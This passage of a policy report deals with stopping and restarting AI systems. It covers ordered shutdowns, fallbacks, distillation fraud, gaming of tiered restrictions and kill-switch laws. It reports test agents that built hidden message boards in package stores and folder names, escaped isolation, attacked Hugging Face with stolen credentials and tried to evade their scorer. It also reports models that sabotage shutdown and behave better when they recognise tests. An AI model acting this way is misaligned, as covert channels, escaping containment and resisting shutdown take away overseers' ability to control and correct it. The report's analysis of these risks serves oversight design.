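Shutting down a system can also remove a safeguard. In July 2013, firefighters responding to a fire on a parked oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Before shutting down an agent, an operator should check which safeguards depend on it. If the payments agent also blocks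 suspicious withdrawals, something else has to take over that job first.

### An ordered stop for the payments agent

An AI agent can combine all these difficulties, and it may also act to avoid being stopped. Perez found no law that specifies the order in which to halt one. The following sequence is one way to do it:

| Step | What happens to the payments agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new tasks | New invoices wait, and the agent can't create sub-agents | The amount of unfinished work stops growing |
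| 2. Remove write access | The agent can read records but can't pay, edit or send anything | New harm stops while staff investigate |
| 3. Revoke credentials | The bank and email provider cancel every key that the agent and its sub-agents hold | Copied keys stop working |
| 4. Settle open tasks | Staff hold the scheduled payments and trace the half-finished transfer | Nobody pays twice or misses an urgent payment |
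| 5. Preserve evidence | The company copies the logs, and the model provider keeps the weights of that version | Investigators can reconstruct what went wrong |
| 6. End the process | The cloud provider shuts down every copy and disables automatic restarts | The agent can't resume on another server |

An ordered stop helps mainly by removing write access early. Suppose the fraud costs $2,000 a minute, an ordered stop takes ten minutes, and an abrupt stop causes $15,000 of missed and duplicate payments. If the agent can keep paying until the last step, the ordered stop costs $20,000, so the abrupt stop is cheaper. If the agent loses write access after one minute, the ordered stop costs $2,000.

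Staff need their own access to the bank for the fourth step, because the agent no longer has any. The safe state depends on the payment. Wages should go out once someone has checked them, since employees rely on the money, but payments to new suppliers can wait until Monday. The order of the steps can also change. If an agent is leaking confidential records, for example, the company has to remove read access at the same time as write access.

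Stopping and restarting an agent is easier if there is a delay before irreversible actions. Perez proposes that the law require a delay for certain high-risk actions, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. In the example, staff have three hours to cancel 30 payments because the agent scheduled them for 5 p.m. If the agent had paid instantly, staff would have had to ask the recipients for the money back.

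An early warning would also help. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that is 37 seconds' notice, which is enough time for software to remove write access but not for managers to discuss whether to remove it.

The company also has to decide who can order a stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A system separate from the agent should therefore check who is giving the order. The company could divide the authority as California's refinery rules do, where any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one. It could go further and let any finance clerk trigger the first two steps, which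 are easy to reverse, while a manager decides on the rest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents showed how hard it can be to find out whose agents need stopping. The company was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised in a store of software packages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to the independent investigation that Perez cites, these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

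Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, but did not know which model the attacker had used. These measures protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents from attacking someone else, which only OpenAI could do.

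OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its internal network. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI therefore traced the attack to its own agents four days after the public disclosure and a week after the last intrusion it reports.

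There had been earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights an alert on June 27, after which on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The later stops were also incomplete, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Nothing | Agents kept the administrator access they had gained a day earlier |
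| July 5 | The package store and the agents' credentials | Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8 |
| July 19–20 | The hacking tests, 22 administrator accounts and 311 message-board folders | Other work with the research models |
| July 23 | All known work with that family of models | One more version, which OpenAI found and shut down on July 29 |

The stop on July 5 included several steps of an ordered shutdown. Staff took the package store offline, preserved its contents, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI had repaired the software but had not dealt with the behaviour that exposed its faults, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Some of the agents came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed. After the restart, they built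 another one by writing messages in folder names.

Stolen credentials also still worked after the agents that stole them had stopped. On July 19, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to create new administrator credentials. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Switching off the models would have stopped the commands but left the program in place. An operator therefore needs a list of its agents and everything they have created.

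These agents were in a test, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Tracing a customer's agent could still be harder, because the model, the program and the credentials may belong to three firms.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests that shows which agent sent them and who is responsible for it. Perez cites proposals for such identifiers by Alan Chan and colleagues. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) quotes US congressman Josh Gottheimer's complaint about agents that "nobody can see" or trace to whoever built them.

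In a simple version, the company that runs an agent registers it and receives a digital signature that is hard to forge. The agent's requests carry the signature, which a bank or website can look up to find the model version and an emergency contact. If something goes wrong, the bank or website can block that agent, all of the company's agents or all agents using the same model version. It can also tell the company to begin an ordered stop.

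This would work well for the faulty payments agent, whose owner wants to hear about problems. It would have been less useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used stolen credentials and sent traffic through other firms' services. An agent that controls its own identifier can leave it out or copy someone else's, so the operator's network would have to attach it. Even then, an agent that found a way around the network could pose as a person.

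Websites could refuse all automated requests without an identifier, but they would need a reliable way to tell agents from people. Identifiers could also let websites track what someone's agents do. A registry could reduce this risk by giving out only a contact address and disclosing the owner's name after a serious incident.

A faster exchange of records might have helped more in July. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, although it is unclear when. If the companies had known whom to call and had compared server names and stolen credentials on July 17, they might have discovered the connection that day.

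### Safe fallback

Once an agent has stopped, something else has to do its essential work. The "safe fallback" proposal is that AI developers should keep a weaker, trusted model ready for important uses, test it in advance and switch to it in an emergency, much as hospitals keep backup generators. The weaker model may not be able to do the same job as the main one. But a good fallback makes it easier for a developer to decide to cut off the main model, because fewer people suffer as a result.

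Replacing an agent is harder than diverting a single question to another model. The fallback needs a record of half-finished tasks and its own credentials, and it may be slower or more limited. Suppose the payments agent handles 400 invoices a day. The fallback can handle 300 and passes the 100 difficult ones to staff, who can check 40 a day. The backlog then grows by 60 invoices a day and reaches 300 after a five-day week.

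The company therefore has to decide which payments matter most, such as wages, taxes and bills from suppliers who might stop deliveries. Perez recommends requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service when their AI stops, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water running. Providing that minimum may not require AI.

A fallback can also share the fault that caused the shutdown. Suppose each of two models has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both models have one. If half of the main model's flaws also affect the fallback, perhaps because the same developer trained both on similar data, that chance is 2.5%, ten times as high. A weaker model may also be easier to deceive with the same false invoice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures across society may become correlated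 if essential institutions share models or infrastructure.

During its emergency, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. Another commercial provider with similar safeguards might not have helped. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face says that AI did in hours what would usually take days, and that using its own servers kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

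This fallback worked, but it was improvised, and the company had unusual expertise in running AI models. Most customers would find the switch harder. Perez argues that firms depend on AI providers more completely than airlines depend on aircraft makers, because airlines have their own engineers and flight data, while AI customers can't inspect the model.

This argument does not include a measurement of dependence. Researchers could use AI outages to measure it by comparing how much essential work gets done at firms that have rehearsed a switch and at firms that have not.

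### Evidence for restarting an agent

Aviation offers a better precedent than stock exchanges for restarting an agent. The 737 MAX's return to service in the US depended on whether the danger was gone, not on a set date or the end of the accident investigation. The regulator specified corrective actions and required them on every aircraft before it could fly again.

That test is harder to apply to an agent that can look for new routes. Replacing a faulty battery can remove the danger of a battery fire, but OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet after the company had closed the first. An operator should therefore give the agent the same task again, in an isolated copy of its environment, and check whether it tries to get around the new restrictions. For the payments agent, the company should also confirm that:

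- the agent rejects the false invoice and new variations of it;
- every old credential fails;
- the company's accounts match the bank's records.

The company can restore the agent's permissions in the reverse of the order in which it removed them. At first the agent only reads invoices, then it prepares payments for a person to approve, and then it makes small payments to known suppliers. Each stage should produce enough evidence to justify the next. If 300 independent payments contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 payments without an error, or seven and a half days' work at 400 a day. These figures apply only to ordinary errors, because a fraudster can invent a trick that was not in the sample.

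After the July attack, OpenAI restarted work case by case, with limits on network access and closer monitoring. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not get automatic clearance. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, whereas on June 27 the test had continued. The company is also building tools to halt all agents of one type or on one task, and to end a test if nobody answers an alert.

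OpenAI says, in hindsight, that its new monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Most of the detail about this case comes from the company that had the failure, and very little of what an ordered stop requires has been tested in public.

A drill would give better evidence at little cost. The company could connect a copy of its payments agent to a dummy bank account and stop the agent halfway through a transfer. It could then measure how long the agent kept acting, how many credentials still worked, how many payments were lost or sent twice, and how soon the fallback took over. Repeating the drill at night, without warning staff, would show whether anyone on duty knows how to order the stop.

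People need practice with even the simplest controls. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

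## How users, companies and models can game a tiered system

A drill tests whether a stop works when everyone involved wants it to. In a real incident, some users will try to get around the restriction, the company may prefer to call the problem minor, and an agent may find another way to continue its task.

### Users who claim a better tier

Looser safeguards for certain groups give other users a reason to pretend they belong. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that fraudsters most often exploited the company's programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic has tightened its checks on all three, so honest applicants now have more to prove. It does not say how many false applications succeeded.

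Outsiders can also reach a restricted model through someone with legitimate access. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group did not use the model for cyberattacks. This was only one leak, but it shows that vetting customers is not enough if contractors can reach the same model.

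The best figures on how well a simple status check works come from social media. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* summarises a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15. Three months after the ban began, the share with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using social media had fallen less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can view some platforms without an account.

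Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), found that many under-16s still had their accounts or could create new ones. These children did not necessarily deceive anyone, since this can happen when a platform never checks ages. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) adds that asking users to state their age is not enough. An AI company that imposed an age limit and counted only the accounts it closed could greatly overestimate the limit's effect.

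### One customer with thousands of accounts

A limit on each account does little to stop someone who has thousands of accounts. The largest known cases involve distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

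That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. According to Ansari, the lowest tier of Anthropic's API allowed 50 requests a minute, so a typical account could have sent a day's requests in about half a minute. No reasonable limit on individual accounts would have caught this.

New accounts are also cheap. Many online services confirm new users' phone numbers by text message, and underground vendors sell these confirmations in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. Confirming 25,000 accounts would therefore cost $6,500 with American numbers and about $123,000 with Japanese ones. These prices are for online platforms in general, and a fraudulent AI account may need other things, such as a means of payment. The Cambridge researchers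 attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. An AI company could also make fraud more expensive by requiring ID, but honest users would lose some privacy, and those without documents would lose access.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts, models and platforms, partly through cloud providers and resellers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when an AI company blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and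 the six companies did not respond to requests for comment. The published numbers come mainly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

Providers can judge accounts together to catch users who spread their requests across many of them. Anthropic looks for similar prompts across hundreds of accounts, and in DeepSeek's case it noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But a class of students doing the same exercise may also send similar prompts at the same time. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixing distillation with other customers' requests, so closing the whole network would have cut off people who had nothing to do with distillation.

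Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how much fraud has grown.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage measures the rate of wrongful bans, because some innocent users never appeal, and fraudsters with spare accounts have little reason to appeal.

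### Other providers and unofficial resellers

A user who loses access can go to a competitor. Traffic on OpenRouter shows how quickly developers can switch models. On June 16, 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, 88% of the traffic to its GLM models went to the older GLM-5.1. Three days later, 80% went to GLM-5.2. *Quantitative Analysis* could not establish whether developers switched by hand or software switched for them. It also quotes an analyst who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers adding GLM to the models they already use.

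Users can also return to the restricted model through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 92 projects that used language models through an API among research papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 21 used at least one reseller that hides where its access comes from and ignores the AI companies' regional limits. A wider search found 17 such resellers, used in 187 papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where AI companies restrict access.

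These users did not always get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers. Regional limits therefore fail to keep some people out and leave others unknowingly relying on a worse model.

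Anthropic and the US agencies recommend that AI companies share information about suspected fraud. This would make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere. It could also spread mistakes, because someone whom one company wrongly suspects might lose access to several services and have to appeal to each.

### Whether a rush could trigger a restriction

A magnet effect can arise in an AI service only if anxious users can move the trigger themselves.

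Suppose 100 businesses each send 8,000 requests an hour to an AI service. One operator slows the service for everyone if the total reaches a million requests an hour. Another operator slows it only if an outside laboratory confirms a serious jailbreak, which has a 5% chance of happening that day. A business that fears a slowdown doubles its requests to finish its work early.

| Businesses that rush | Requests an hour | Under the usage trigger | Chance of a restriction under the jailbreak trigger |
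|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | Normal service | 5% |
| 10 | 880,000 | Normal service | 5% |
| 25 | 1,000,000 | Restriction | 5% |
| 100 | 1,600,000 | Restriction | 5% |

With the usage trigger, 25 worried businesses are enough to cause the restriction, even if nobody has misused the model. If normal use is already 9,200 requests per business, nine businesses are enough. A business that hears others are rushing to use the model has good reason to join them.

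With the jailbreak trigger, a rumour might still persuade every business to rush its requests, but those requests would not make the laboratory more likely to confirm a jailbreak. One business's rush therefore gives the others no reason to follow, unless the servers are close to overloading.

Nobody appears to have documented a magnet effect in an AI service. An operator can make one less likely by capping each customer's use separately, so that a business rushing to use the service exhausts only its own allowance. But separate caps give customers a reason to split their work among several accounts.

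A trigger based on the share of dangerous answers can fail in the opposite way, because extra harmless requests lower the share. If 800 of 800,000 answers are dangerous, the share is 0.1%. If every business then doubles its harmless requests, the share falls to about 0.05%, although there are still 800 dangerous answers. A malicious user with many accounts could dilute the share on purpose. The operator can guard against this by also counting dangerous answers.

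A competitor or vandal could push up a count to get the service restricted. An outside finding is harder to fake, since the laboratory has to reproduce the jailbreak, but it may take days. An operator could use a count to trigger a short, mild restriction and require a confirmed finding before taking a severe step.

### Hidden restrictions and random thresholds

Anyone who knows a threshold can stay just below it, so operators have a reason to keep thresholds secret. According to The Next Web, the September advisory goes further, suggesting that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know.

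Even an accurate detector could cause many honest users to receive altered answers. Suppose 10,000 of a company's ten million accounts are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than half of the users receiving altered answers would be innocent. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, but these users could not appeal a restriction they didn't know about.

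Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic designed Fable 5 to silently send some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and AI researchers objected. The day after the release, the company promised to show users every such diversion and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

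A milder option is to publish the rule but vary the threshold at random. Suppose an operator suspends any account for the rest of the day once it has sent ten requests that a classifier flags. A malicious user can safely send nine a day. If the operator instead draws a threshold between 6 and 14 each morning, with every number equally likely, the user can safely send only five, and sending nine would get the account suspended on 44% of days.

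But a virologist whose ordinary work produces seven flags a day was safe under the fixed rule and would lose access on 22% of days under the random one. She can't plan around this, so the operator would have to exempt vetted users like her, which would make vetted status more attractive to fraudsters. Random thresholds don't necessarily prevent a rush either. Halts in the first Ackert experiment were partly random, and students who faced a closure still traded faster.

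A compromise is to publish what leads to a restriction and how severe the restriction will be, keep how detection works secret, and tell people when they are restricted. Fraudsters would learn something from each notice, but honest users could appeal.

### Companies that grade their own incidents

A company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it will rarely reach, and it can grade an incident just below the level that requires a costly response. It can also impose a mild restriction to put off a more expensive one.

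Suppose a fault does $30 million of harm a day, and the company expects to pay for a tenth of it. A mild restriction would prevent half the harm and cost the company $0.5 million a day. A total shutdown would prevent all of it, but cost the company $10 million a day and its customers $3 million. The company would lose $2 million a day with the restriction and $10 million with the shutdown, so it prefers the restriction. But the restriction would cost everyone combined $15.5 million a day, while the shutdown would cost $13 million.

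It is hard to tell how often companies act on such incentives. Perez counts hundreds of incidents that somebody could have stopped but didn't, though the data don't show why. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, which may have been an honest mistake. X's paywall on Grok looks more like a mild restriction that delayed a stronger one, but X added broader measures less than a week later.

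A restriction can also serve a company's commercial interests. Anthropic cited both national security and its terms of service to justify diverting requests about AI development. Those terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company that wants to slow self-improving AI should itself stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

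Better evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

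AI regulators could look for an unusual number of incidents graded just below the level that would require a shutdown. They could also have outsiders grade a random sample of incidents, including some that the company called trivial. Outside graders need access to confidential records and enough expertise to understand them, and waiting for their decision can prolong the harm. A government grader might also misuse the power to stop a company's service.

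Outsiders may gain some access to AI companies. According to Perez, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host embedded evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that the proposal concerns the pace of AI development but leaves open how to stop a system already in use.

Automatic escalation would make it harder for a company to use a mild restriction to avoid a stronger one. The company would have to move to the next tier by a set time unless tests showed that the restriction was working. But a working restriction can fail a test by mistake. Suppose this happens 5% of the time, and a company imposes 20 mild restrictions a year that all work. If it tests each one once, it will escalate needlessly about once a year. Requiring two failed tests in a row reduces this to about once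 in 20 years, provided the errors are independent. However, when a restriction really has failed, the harm continues until the second test.

### Models that evade tests or restrictions

Tests may also fail because the system behaves better when someone is watching. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen had designed that deception, but an AI model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested.

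A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when deciding whether to reopen a system. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, so it would pass a rule that allows reopening below 0.5%. More realistic tests, such as replaying customers' past tasks, would help, though they raise privacy problems. Restoring permissions in stages also helps, but exposes some customers to the remaining fault.

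Models may also interfere with the shutdown itself. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Newer models have since evaded restrictions outside tests of that kind. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got back onto the internet after losing access, and Perez notes that they also tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. If a shutdown had depended on the scorer's results, the agents might have been able to prevent it.

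The trigger should therefore rely on records that the agent cannot change, and the restriction should work without the agent's cooperation. For the agent that pays suppliers, the company can ask its bank to refuse more than $50,000 of automated payments a day. As long as the agent has no access to the account that sets the limit, it can't raise the limit by misreporting its work or ignoring an instruction. But the bank's rule checks only the amount, so it would let through a fraudulent invoice for $40,000 and hold up a genuine one for $60,000 until someone approved it.

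## Laws and proposals for partial and total stops

When a company prefers a milder restriction than the danger requires, someone outside the company may have to order a stronger one. Few laws give anyone that power. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He counted public powers to order a halt, private duties to carry one out, and duties to build in a way to halt the system.

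### Seven laws with binding requirements

| Law | Who can stop what | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Users of a high-risk system suspend it; authorities can take systems and models off the market | A risk, or a breach of the rules |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
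| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Companies suspend or recall a system; state agencies can require it | A serious incident |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious |
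| China's rules on human-like chatbots (2026) | Providers limit functions or stop the service; regulators can order suspension | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a fault |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A developer revokes a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others target a service or one customer's use of it.

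Under the EU act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let a human overseer interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", which the act does not define. A company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but the company judges this itself. No public authority can use the stop button. National authorities can give a company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

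These duties can fall on a company that is unable to carry them out. If a recruitment firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, the firm takes over the original provider's duties for that system, even if the original provider still runs the model. The original provider must then give the firm information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help it show that the system meets the rules.

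The Korean emergency shutdown has a similar gap. Anyone who receives a shutdown request must comply unless they have a good reason not to, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a valid request to use a function it was never required to build. The power to request a shutdown is also spread across the central government, so no agency is clearly responsible for using it.

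China comes closest to having a graduated shutdown in law. For human-like chatbots, regulators can suspend new user registration, suspend related services, and order the whole service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. A separate technical document covers individual users, whom Perez leaves out of his count. Providers must suspend anyone who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Someone who knows the rule can avoid suspension by entering such material only four times a day, with harmless requests in between. Perez notes that the Chinese rules were built to control information, so the same tiers that limit a dangerous model can also enforce censorship.

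In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but do not authorize anyone to interrupt the model. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none of these laws requires the operator to end a conversation with a user in distress.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that provides for delaying or halting the development or release of a dangerous model, but not for stopping one already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes a little further by telling developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user.

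### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the operator also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model in its first year, when its dangers are least familiar. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually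 and could close this gap.

The press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" the most powerful systems. In the bill itself, throttling is optional:

| What a company could do | Status in the bill |
|---|---|
| Stop the model from running | Required |
| End users' access | Required |
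| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Required |
| Shut the system down | Required |
| Slow the model, or reduce access or computing power | The department must consider requiring it |
| Disable or restrict one capability | The department must consider requiring it |
| Move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version | The department must consider requiring it |

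The department could therefore write rules that require total shutdown and account suspension, with little in between. But if it interpreted "pattern of use" to include writing software exploits, suspending that pattern would amount to disabling a capability.

The bill's heading refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which echoes the 2023 report by O'Brien and colleagues. That framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. The government's emergency power would apply only once the department has determined that a "covered incident" has occurred, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

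- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights.

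This trigger comes late for ordinary harm. If a model had caused eight deaths and $60 million of damage without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own, the department would still have to wait. A graduated shutdown is most useful before the trigger is met, when a small restriction might prevent further deaths.

The bill sets no minimum level of harm for concealment and unintended goals, so a coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might count as a covered incident. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and a literal reading could overwhelm the department with trivial reports. Emergency orders must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not tell the department to weigh the damage that an order would do. The department has to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general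 rules, but not when it orders a particular shutdown.

The bill also may not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption stopped applying once the agents left that environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

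### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had done so. The department would check the company's compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report to Congress. Perez notes that no other proposal he examined requires a company to preserve the weights and records when it stops a system.

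A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a company might wait a week for the first review of a mistaken shutdown. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill has no clause on when an order expires or what evidence is needed to lift it. A company that had fixed its model would have to persuade officials or a court without knowing what test they would apply, as Anthropic had to in June.

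The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking those on emergency orders. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would strongly deter it. But a company earning more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from its system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines, although the government could also take it to court.

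In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones, but not that they should prevent states from going further. The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

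### California's two failed bills

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered a model's training, the model itself and every modified version the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry one out, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

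That bill was more specific than Lieu's about the extent of a shutdown but contained no milder steps. Perez finds that neither bill specifies the order in which a company should apply its measures. For an agent, the order can determine whether a payment goes out twice or a stolen key keeps working.

The PAUSE Act, a smaller Californian proposal from 2026, set out a partial stop more completely than either. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying to a user who made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. A human moderator would then have reviewed the message in context and decided what to do. The bill would have barred the company from describing the pause as a punishment.

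The bill, which did not become law, specified what would trigger a stop, how much would be stopped, and how a conversation could be reopened. These rules were easier to set for a single conversation than they would be for a whole model, because stopping one conversation doesn't affect other users. But a slow moderator could leave a person in crisis waiting for an answer.

### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

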